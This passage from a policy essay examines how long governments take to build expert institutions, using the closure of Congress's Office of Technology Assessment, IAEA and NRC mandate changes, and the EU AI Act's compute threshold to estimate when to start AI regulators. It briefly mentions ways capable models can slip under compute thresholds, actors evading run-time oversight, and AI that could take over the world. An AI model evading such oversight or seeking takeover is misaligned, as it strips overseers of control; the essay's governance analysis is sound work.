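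For each assessment, OTA's staff defined the question with the help of contractors and an outside panel. They gathered evidence, consulted experts and interested groups, and sent a draft to other specialists for review. This usually took 18 months to two years, during which committees could ask for briefings, testimony or an interim report. The final report had to set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, and could not recommend a single one (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*).

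OTA was publishing reports by August 1974, less than two years after the Act. Its staff grew from 42 in 1974 to 151 in 1977, but its reputation took longer to build. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for its budget, passed on colleagues' complaints that its studies were mediocre and mostly went unused. One early director drew up his own list of priorities, which Congress disliked, and lasted less than a year, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). His successor, John Gibbons, served for 14 years and kept OTA out of political arguments as far as he could.

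By 1984 even the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought OTA's quality control was as careful as that of Congress's other research agencies. But it also accused OTA's staff of setting out to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield. An OTA study had cast doubt on whether the shield would work. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage objected that all three were already unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. OTA took about five years to reach full staffing and between 12 and 19 years to earn wide respect.

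### The closure

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 and set out to cut Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost $22 million a year, closed on 29 September 1995, less than eleven months after the election. Its closing notice (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996) gives its full-time staff as 143, while Houghton (1995) thanked more than 200 people in *In Memoriam*. The larger figure probably includes temporary staff and contractors.

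Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, argued that OTA duplicated the work of CRS and of GAO, the federal auditor. Robert Walker, the chairman of the House science committee, complained that its reports often came out after Congress had written the law. Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased towards liberal policies. Its neutrality had left it with few supporters. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. Ordinary members could not request studies, so many newly elected members hardly knew what OTA did.

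OTA's main defender was Amo Houghton, a Republican who supported smaller government. He argued that members of Congress already got plenty of advice, but that much of it came from people with an agenda. He proposed cutting 50 of OTA's 190 jobs, reducing its budget to $15 million and moving what was left into CRS. The House voted to transfer OTA's functions to CRS, but the Senate appropriations committee said a merger would substantially harm CRS, and the transfer did not become law.

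### What survived

OTA's staff spent their last months finishing as many studies as they could. They expected to publish 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with about 50 in a normal year, though they had to cut some short. They abandoned several large studies, including one on protecting against terrorists armed with weapons of mass destruction.

Princeton University's *The OTA Legacy* still makes the full set of OTA's reports available, and the agency's permanent records went to the National Archives (2020). But Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, noted in a letter written on its last day that the published collection left out testimony and the memos and letters that answered informal questions (*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, 1995). He also credited the staff with creating "a process, a culture, and a body of work", of which only the body of work could be archived. Former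 staff still knew which experts were reliable and how to word a question so that both parties would accept it, but they now worked for other employers.

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA still exists in law. To revive it, Congress would have to fund it and appoint a board. The board would choose a director, who would have to find an office and hire analysts. Keeping the Act therefore saves only the time needed to pass a new law.

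### Rebuilding at GAO

In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. GAO chose to assess the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, consulted 35 outside experts and published its report in November 2002. Two more assessments followed, in 2004 and 2005. GAO then published none for five years, three in 2010 and 2011, and none for nearly four years after that.

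The programme had very little money. For 2005 GAO asked for $545,000 and four new posts, enough for one assessment a year. That year the House rejected an amendment that would have given GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre.

Other members tried to revive OTA itself. Representative Rush Holt introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 that had 87 and 65 cosponsors but got no further than a subcommittee. Starting in 2011, Holt and then Mark Takano proposed budget amendments, most for $2.5 million, about a ninth of OTA's old budget. All failed, including one in 2016 by 179 votes to 223. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget law did not include the money.

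In 2018 Congress also commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit organisation, to study the scientific advice available to Congress. The study, published in October 2019, recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser. It did not assess whether to revive OTA. Michael McCord, who sat on the study's panel, told Congress he would not call reviving OTA a terrible idea, but pointed out that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that".

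By then GAO was already expanding. In January 2019, with encouragement from Congress, it created a team for science, technology assessment and data analysis, starting with 49 staff (GAO, 2019). The team grew to 116 in 2021 (GAO, 2022). GAO expected it to reach 149 by September 2022, more than OTA's full-time staff when it closed (*September 2022 Update*, 2022), and later projected 175 for 2025 (*Science and Technology*, 2025).

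By early 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments, 53 two-page briefings and 67 audits of government science programmes. It advised members or their staff more than 90 times in 2024, sometimes within a day. In 2023 and 2024, it and other GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills, including several on AI.

GAO says it has substantially closed the gaps that the 2019 study found, but it is judging its own work. The team has more people than OTA had, but many of them audit government programmes, and the team published only six full assessments in 2024. In 2019, two advocacy groups doubted that an organisation of auditors could learn to look far ahead. GAO has since issued its first reports on technologies that may matter in the long term, and its assessments set out policy options, as OTA's did.

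The new capacity is already under budget pressure. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) listed 44 technology assessments since 2019, including some still under way. But GAO's budget had been flat since 2024, and its request for 2027 would leave the agency with 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of the 2024 financial year. If the science team shrank in proportion, it would lose about 18 of its 175 posts.

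### Hard to rebuild, or unwanted?

| What happened | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans won Congress and closed OTA | November 1994 to September 1995 | Under 11 months |
| OTA first grew to full size | 1974 to 1977 | About 3 years |
| GAO produced its trial assessment | 2001 to November 2002 | About 1 year |
| Congress had no dedicated team | September 1995 to January 2019 | Over 23 years |
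| GAO's team grew from 49 to about 149 | January 2019 to September 2022 | Under 4 years |

Nearly all of the 23-year gap had political causes. GAO produced an acceptable assessment about a year after Congress asked for one, and both OTA and GAO's team reached full size within four years of getting the money. Congress could also revive a closed body when it wanted to. It stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures, in 1995 and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

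Rebuilding from nothing would probably take more than four years, though. GAO's team started inside an established agency, with 49 people and the experience of more than a dozen assessments. OTA had none of these advantages when it started, and although it hired quickly, it needed at least another seven years to win over its critics. If Congress had set up a successor in 1996, the new office might have had a full staff by 2000 but not a comparable reputation until about 2008.

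The closure may also have weakened the political will to rebuild OTA. Members of Congress who arrived after 1995 had never received an OTA briefing, so they had less reason to support reviving the office.

### Whether other bodies had filled the gap

Packard had assured the House that GAO, CRS and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, could do OTA's work. Congress at first turned to the National Academies, requesting 59 of their reports in 1997 and 1998, compared with about 22 in a typical two-year Congress. By 2001 and 2002 the number had returned to normal. The Academies' studies took 18 months on average, plus six to nine months to arrange a contract, so they were slower than the OTA reports that critics had called too slow. They also usually recommended what Congress should do, whereas many members wanted a neutral account of their options.

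CRS wrote mostly short answers to members' questions. In 1999 it moved many of its science analysts into units covering subjects such as energy and health. Its managers thought this improved their work, but Peter Blair, who wrote a book on OTA, thought it seriously weakened CRS's coverage of science policy. GAO published only three technology assessments in the first ten years after OTA closed.

A better argument for the closure is that Congress did not miss OTA much. If members had badly wanted long, neutral studies, they could have kept asking the National Academies for them. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center concluded in 2019 that Congress received an enormous amount of advice but struggled to absorb it. Congress had 38% fewer committee staff in 2015 than in 1981, so fewer people had time to read a long report. On this view, reviving OTA alone would have done little good.

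But the 2019 study did find unmet needs. The American Institute of Physics reported that congressional staff wanted a "standing roster of experts" to consult, because each office relied on its own contact list. OTA had worked with thousands of outside experts. It is much harder to show that Congress passed worse laws without OTA, since nobody can know what its reports would have changed.

### How unused expertise decays

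An agency that closes loses its team at once, while one that stays open with nothing to do loses its expertise more slowly, as experienced people leave and their replacements have no cases to learn from. Suppose an idle agency has 100 experienced staff and a tenth of those remaining leave each year. It fills every vacancy, so its headcount stays at 100, but the recruits never get enough practice to qualify. It would have 59 experienced people after five years, 35 after ten and eight after 24.

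A busy agency can also lose expertise when it cuts staff. The Pentagon office that oversees the testing of new weapons lost a large part of its workforce in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In a small specialist team, one departure can leave nobody who understands a particular subject. This is one reason the turnover at the small US AI testing body matters more than one would expect from the numbers alone.

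Technical knowledge also goes out of date even when people stay in their jobs. An OTA analyst's 1995 knowledge of computers would have been little use by 2019, but the ability to run an assessment that both parties trusted would still have been valuable. AI testers' technical knowledge goes out of date much faster, so a team that stopped testing for a year might have to relearn much of its work.

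An institution built before it is needed therefore needs real work from the start. GAO averaged only about one technology assessment a year between 2002 and 2019, but that was enough to give it a method and some experienced people when Congress wanted more. The reactor specialists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired for plants that were never built could at least work on safety reviews after Fukushima. An AI regulator waiting for its powers could test models that companies volunteer, as the existing testing bodies do. It would also need to practise issuing refusals, which those bodies don't do, by drafting mock ones and having outside lawyers challenge them.

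## When an early mandate no longer fits

An agency can keep its staff busy and skilled but still do its job badly if legislators wrote its mandate for an older technology. This risk is the main argument against building AI institutions early.

The underlying problem is the Collingridge dilemma from the first section, which David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. By the time a technology's effects are obvious, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). One of his examples was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could predict the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of the later difficulty to people who have come to depend on the technology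 and obstruct control.

A government that acts early may find that its own regulator has become hard to change. Four things can get locked in:

- Legal scope, meaning what the institution may deal with. The 1906 US drug law let officials seize a mislabelled medicine but not an untested one.
- Technical thresholds. The first general safeguards rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped at reactors of 100 megawatts, and countries were soon buying larger ones.
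- Staff expertise. People trained on one technology may judge the next by the wrong standards.
- The interests of those already regulated. Makers of drugs approved before 1962 fought for decades to keep them on sale.

### IAEA safeguards after Iraq

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had agreed to put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors visited the plants Iraq declared and mainly checked that the declared material was still there. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly on a site the IAEA had been visiting.

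The gap existed partly because the IAEA was not in the habit of using all its powers. Its agreements already let it request special inspections of undeclared sites, but it had not used these inspections to look for hidden plants. In 1995 it started using more of its existing powers, for example by testing dust for traces of secret nuclear work.

The International Atomic Energy Agency needed governments' consent for wider access. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each country can choose to sign. The protocol is meant to help inspectors detect undeclared activities as well as check declared ones, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that countries must report on their fuel research, nuclear waste and trade in sensitive equipment, and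 that inspectors may visit more places.

Because the Protocol is voluntary, the IAEA has had to widen its mandate one country at a time. IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists the dates. Australia was first, in December 1997, and only five countries had a protocol in force by the end of 1998. Most EU members followed in April 2004 and the United States in January 2009, more than ten years after signing. Iraq's protocol entered into force in October 2012, 21 years after the discovery. By the end of 2024, 143 countries had a protocol in force, and the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, welcomes three more.

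Another 47 countries had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Brazil, which enriches uranium, opposes making the voluntary protocol the standard, Hiroshima for Peace reports. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the terms provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions.

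A smaller correction has also been slow. The IAEA used to exempt countries with very little nuclear material from most checks. In 2005 its board decided this was a weakness and rewrote the standard text, but the IAEA reports that 15 countries still had the old version at the end of 2024.

Fischer observed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when all was well and gave it more to do when things went badly. If he was right, the IAEA could not have expected much wider powers before 1991, even if its staff had spotted the gap.

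### Reactor rules written around water

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote most of its licensing rules for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. Its emergency cooling rule, for example, limits how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may get. Some newer designs dissolve the fuel in molten salt, so they have no such tubes. A company seeking a license for such a design and the NRC have to work out which rules apply and what should replace the others.

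Many advanced reactor designs fit neither of the two older licensing routes, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). In January 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write a framework for any type of reactor. The commissioners approved the new rule, known as Part 53, in March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026). That was more than seven years after the law passed but before the December 2027 deadline.

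The NRC calls Part 53 its first new reactor licensing framework in decades. Under it, companies can use a risk analysis of their own design to justify how they will meet the safety standards, and can complete licensing in stages. They can still use the older routes. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) points out that Part 53 arrived during a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules under a presidential order, so a company that plans around it may have to adjust again.

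The older rules made other designs harder to license, but not impossible. In December 2023, for example, the NRC let Kairos Power build a test reactor cooled by molten salt. Owners of light-water plants had little reason to press for a new framework, because the old one suited their plants.

### A bill without general-purpose models

The EU caught a similar gap in its AI Act before the act became law. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems mainly by their purpose, such as hiring or diagnosis. A general-purpose model can sort job applications, write software and answer medical questions, so it has no single purpose to classify it by.

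National governments agreed on some rules for general-purpose AI in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added its own in June 2023, and negotiators settled on a separate chapter in December 2023. Algolia's *Article 52a* shows an earlier text in which the article on the most powerful models has a letter in its number, apparently because legislators inserted it between existing articles.

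Legislators could add the chapter quickly because nobody had yet hired staff or spent money under a final law. Putting it into practice took longer, and the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026.

### Training-compute thresholds

The new chapter needed a test for which models deserved the strictest rules. Legislators chose training compute, the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP. For many language models, a common estimate is:

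*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling the parameters doubles this to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The larger model would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training. The Act then presumes that the model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and its developer must assess and reduce serious risks. Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is also a useful guide to how well models do on standard tests, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

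But the threshold increasingly covers models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably reached it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) calls the threshold outdated because it reflects the technology of 2023.

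The threshold can also miss capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, and the presumption would no longer cover it. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original compute.

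Models can also become more capable after training by using more compute at run time, for example to reason through many steps before answering or to try several answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more run-time compute. The EU threshold does not count run-time compute, and neither did the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

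Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt many ordinary models, but it would also exempt more of the capable models trained with little compute, so no single number can solve both problems. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to help local companies.

The threshold is more defensible as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the threshold is only one of several ways to identify a risky model under the Act. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as risky, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. Such a designation depends on someone testing the model and noticing the danger.

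Overseeing models at run time would take different skills and access than overseeing training. An office that reviews one report per training run would have to make sense of vast numbers of automated requests while protecting users' privacy. Ansari rated 20 ways of doing this and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use, but that none was adequate against a well-resourced state trying to evade oversight.

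### Ways to keep a mandate up to date

Legislators can let officials change technical details without a new law. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or national governments object, normally within three months.

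The Commission has been slow to use this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, but in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change. Ordinary legislation can be quick when politicians want it. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's high-risk rules, took eight months from proposal to law. But postponing a rule is easier than agreeing on a better one. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the amendment mostly delayed the rules and left the Act's excessive demands in place.

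A power to amend also allows only the changes its wording covers. The Commission can add uses to the Act's annex of high-risk systems, but it could not have used a power like that to add a whole chapter on general-purpose models. Companies lose some certainty too, because the threshold could change while they are training a model.

Review clauses require an agency to reconsider its rules at set times. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looked at 32 American initiatives to review or revise rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the paper could not confirm that agencies had kept any of these promises. Other agencies studied their rules but changed nothing. The highway safety agency, for instance, published reports on how well its rules had worked, but staff knew of no case in which it had used the reports to revise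 a rule.

Only five of the 32 met the researchers' definition of planned adaptation, which requires a commitment to reconsider a policy and an organised effort to gather new evidence for the review. The most developed of the five covers air pollution. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency has had to review its health standards every five years. The agency often ran late and began some reviews only after lawsuits, but it completed reviews for all six main pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Congress also paid for research on airborne particles, timed to inform the reviews. The particle standard had first covered visible smoke and later moved to much smaller particles, which studies had linked more strongly to disease.

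In all five programmes, one group assessed the evidence and another decided whether to change the rule, as the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA do in aviation. Outsiders usually had to impose these arrangements, because agencies had little money to reopen old rules and worried about looking weak. McCray and colleagues also suspect that companies would often rather have a poor rule than one that keeps changing. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) describes a 2016 conference where experts discussed extending the approach to self-driving cars and synthetic biology, but those discussions don't show that it works in either field.

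Sunset clauses go further and end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, as with the FDA's user fees. They force legislators to look at the law again, but a useful programme can lapse by accident. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew the law authorising federal security inspections of high-risk chemical plants, and the inspectors had to stop. Sunset clauses create more uncertainty for companies and staff than the other remedies do, because the programme's survival depends on one vote.

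### Does building early make change slower?

| Case | Gap apparent | Correction agreed | Correction in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | 1991 | 1997 | 5 countries by the end of 1998, 143 by the end of 2024 |
| US reactor rules | By 2019 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 2022 | December 2023 | Enforceable from August 2026 |

Agreement took about six years at the IAEA, at least seven at the NRC and one or two in the EU. The NRC's figure is a minimum because the agency had published a policy on advanced reactors in 1986. The EU was still amending a bill, while the other two had to change rules that governments and companies already followed.

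These times give some support to people who would rather wait. The NRC took seven years to write Part 53, while its predecessor went from its first mandate to its first permits in two years. A new agency can write rules for current technology without fitting them around old ones.

But an existing agency can keep working while it changes. The NRC licensed a molten-salt design before Part 53 was ready, and the IAEA could send trained inspectors to Iraq in 1991. An inspectorate founded that year would probably have needed years to reach its first inspection, as the IAEA had. Röhrlich adds in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear controls were limited to what governments would accept and were never the most foolproof available. Waiting for a perfect mandate might therefore have produced no inspectorate at all.

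Waiting also doesn't prevent vested interests from forming. Power companies would have invested in light-water reactors under almost any regulator, and AI developers are investing now. The case for waiting is stronger for legal scope and thresholds, which legislators can set more accurately once they know more. Alternatively, they can give an AI regulator a broad scope from the start and leave the thresholds to rules that it can revise. This gives officials more discretion and makes it harder for companies to predict what the regulator will require.

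## Working back from a capability date: when to start building AI institutions

A government that builds an AI institution too early pays for idle staff and may lock in an outdated mandate, but if it starts too late, the institution won't be ready when a dangerous capability arrives. The government can weigh these risks with a short calculation.

### The start-date formula

Let A be the number of years until the capability arrives, and let L be the lead time, counted here from the decision to build until the institution reaches steady capacity. The latest the government can decide to build and still have the institution ready in time is D = A − L years from now. If the capability is six years away and the institution takes four years to build, the government can wait at most two years.

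Nobody knows A, so D is uncertain too. Suppose each year that the institution stands ready before the capability arrives costs h, and each year that the capability exists without a working institution costs g. A government that has picked a start date can ask whether to put it off by another month:

- If D falls after the chosen date, the institution would have been early, so the delay saves a month of h.
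- If D falls before the chosen date, the institution would have been late anyway, so the delay adds a month of g.

Let p be the chance that D falls before the chosen date. The delay then saves (1 − p) × h on average and costs p × g. Later dates have a higher p, so waiting pays only until the two are equal:

*p × g = (1 − p) × h, which gives p = h / (g + h)*

Shops use the same formula to decide how much stock to order when they can't predict demand.

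Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator costs $100 million a year and that each year without it adds one percentage point to the chance of a $90 billion disaster. Each year the regulator is late then costs $900 million on average, nine times as much as each year it is early. The formula gives p = 1/(9 + 1), so the government should pick the start date that leaves a 10% chance of being late.

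Suppose A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 12 years, and L is 4. D then lies between −2 and 8, and its 10th percentile is −1. The best time to start was a year ago. The best remaining choice is to start now, and waiting gets expensive:

| Start | Chance of being late | Average years idle | Average years unready | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 3.2 | 0.2 | $500 million |
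| In 2 years | 40% | 1.8 | 0.8 | $900 million |
| In 4 years | 60% | 0.8 | 1.8 | $1.7 billion |

If the institution takes one year to build, D lies between 1 and 11, and its 10th percentile is 2. The government should wait two years, and may learn something useful in the meantime. With these figures, it should immediately start building any institution that takes more than three years.

The best start date also depends on how bad it is to be early or unready. If lock-in triples the harm from starting early, being unready is only three times as bad as being early. The best plan is then to be ready by the 25th percentile of D, which means starting six months from now. Uncertainty about L makes the best start earlier. If L is equally likely to be two or six years, its average is still four, but the best start moves back to two years ago.

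The formula counts every year without a ready institution as equally harmful. If the first such year could bring an irreversible disaster, the government should start earlier than the date the formula gives.

### How far forecasts of A disagree

Different dangers arrive at different times, so A has to refer to a particular capability. Models can already break into hardened company networks, as the British institute's tests showed in November 2026. A is therefore zero for an institution meant to deal with that ability, and the government can only limit how late the institution will be. Forecasters disagree much more about when AI will be able to do AI research by itself, an ability that could bring other dangerous capabilities sooner.

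Many forecasts rely on the time horizons that METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that it was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the older rate. The best public models had reached 27 hours, so another year at this pace would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

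ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace, an error that large would shift the date at which models reach a given time horizon by only about four months.

How far this progress carries over to ordinary work is less clear. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of its tasks are self-contained software problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. Models do worse when a task requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of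 the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark projections with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. A projection from benchmark scores puts the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's own data imply about 12 minutes. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail and may be further ahead.

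METR had inside access to Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

That estimate was the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March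 2028.

Other experts expect a much longer wait, at least for a broader milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predictions.

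This panel has been too cautious at least once. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, so this doesn't show that the panel's dates for whole occupations are wrong. But the panel gave those dates before that result and before METR's autumn reports.

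The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should stop arguing about a single date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written in early 2026, he gives a median date of 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His 80% range runs from three to 100 years away.

| Forecast or goal | Milestone | Date | Latest start if L is 4 years |
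|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2023 |
| OpenAI's goal | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | March 2024 |
| Ord, 10th percentile | AI that could take over the world | Early 2029 | Early 2025 |
| Ord, median | AI that could take over the world | 2038 | 2034 |
| Superforecasters, median | AI better than most professionals | 2047 | 2043 |
| Experts, median | AI better than most professionals | 2050 | 2046 |

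With the costs in the example, the best time to start under Ord's forecast is early 2025, because the formula uses the early end of the range. A minister who heard only Ord's median would conclude that more than seven years were left before work had to start. The same could be true of some experts whose median is 2050, if they also give a 10% chance of arrival by 2030.

### Whether past lead times apply to AI

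The evidence on L comes from older and mostly slower technologies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably, and that private companies develop much of it. Hatz replies that even a poor match can be useful, for example by showing that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

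Rapid progress makes A smaller, but it doesn't speed up parliamentary votes or court appeals. The political stages will probably take about as long for AI as they did for reactors or medicines, unless a crisis speeds them up. The technical stages could differ more. Many people at AI companies already know how to test a model, so a regulator that can hire them despite paying less has less training to do. But it may come to depend on the firms it oversees for staff and information.

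AI tools could also shorten the technical stages. The invented regulator in the first section took 6.5 years to build, including two years in which staff were trained while standards were written. Halving the time for both tasks would cut the total to 5.5 years, and eliminating it would still leave 4.5 years to pass the law, set up the office and hire people. AI might help with those stages too, by drafting the bill or screening applications, but legislators would still have to agree on the bill.

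These savings may also come too late, because AI that can replace a trained examiner might arrive at about the same time as the capability the examiner was meant to judge. For now, AI tools are most useful for work that can be checked, such as writing and running test software. METR found models poor at designing good tests, which is a large part of a testing body's job.

Fast progress can even make L longer, because a regulator has to keep replacing tests that have become too easy for models and train people to use the new ones. The British institute had to replace its hacking tests for this reason.

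### Start now, prepare or wait

Supporters of starting now can rely on the formula, since most lead times in the historical cases exceed three years. Ord warns that a minister who responds to uncertainty by picking the most convenient forecast is like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk, argued in *Allocating Risk Mitigation across Time* (2015) that more people will probably work on a risk as it gets closer, so an extra person achieves more by working early, and on dangers that might come soon.

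The main argument for waiting is that early work may be aimed at the wrong problem. Ord called this "nearsightedness" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He thought research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades too early. He recommended starting with work that would be useful whatever the danger turned out to be, such as training people, building influence and finding out which risks matter most.

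Ord made an exception for work that has to be done in a long sequence of steps, which must start early no matter how many people join later. He was unsure how much this mattered, because the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most. Regulators and inspectorates have often taken much longer to build, so the exception probably matters more for them.

A government can combine the two approaches by preparing drafts and setting up a small core team now, then expanding later. If the core team cuts the remaining lead time in the example from four years to two, the best time for the expensive expansion moves from a year ago to a year from now. The lead time L falls only if the team shortens stages on the critical path, for example by drafting the law or learning how to train recruits, and writing reports alone would not do that.

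Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, recommends something similar for treaties, but with less done in advance. He thinks governments' views of AI will change too often during long negotiations for an early agreement to survive. He expects governments to act in a crisis, when they will need short, separable proposals that are already prepared. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the arms race. But preparing proposals doesn't train inspectors, and an emergency treaty with nobody to enforce it would still leave years of work to do.

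Waiting until the risks are clearer makes sense if the warning comes at least L years before the danger. An existing agency that only needs to start collecting reports from companies might manage with a year's notice. A new licensing regulator would need several years' notice, but recent forecasts have shifted within months. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had hardly moved (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), but in November it brought them forward sharply.

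Some revisions to forecasts also overshoot. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March Cotra considered this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original prediction, although it had added harder tasks by then. A government that followed each new forecast would have changed its plans repeatedly without learning much about the date.

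### Slowing development to gain time

A government or company could instead try to increase A. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on tools to pace automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

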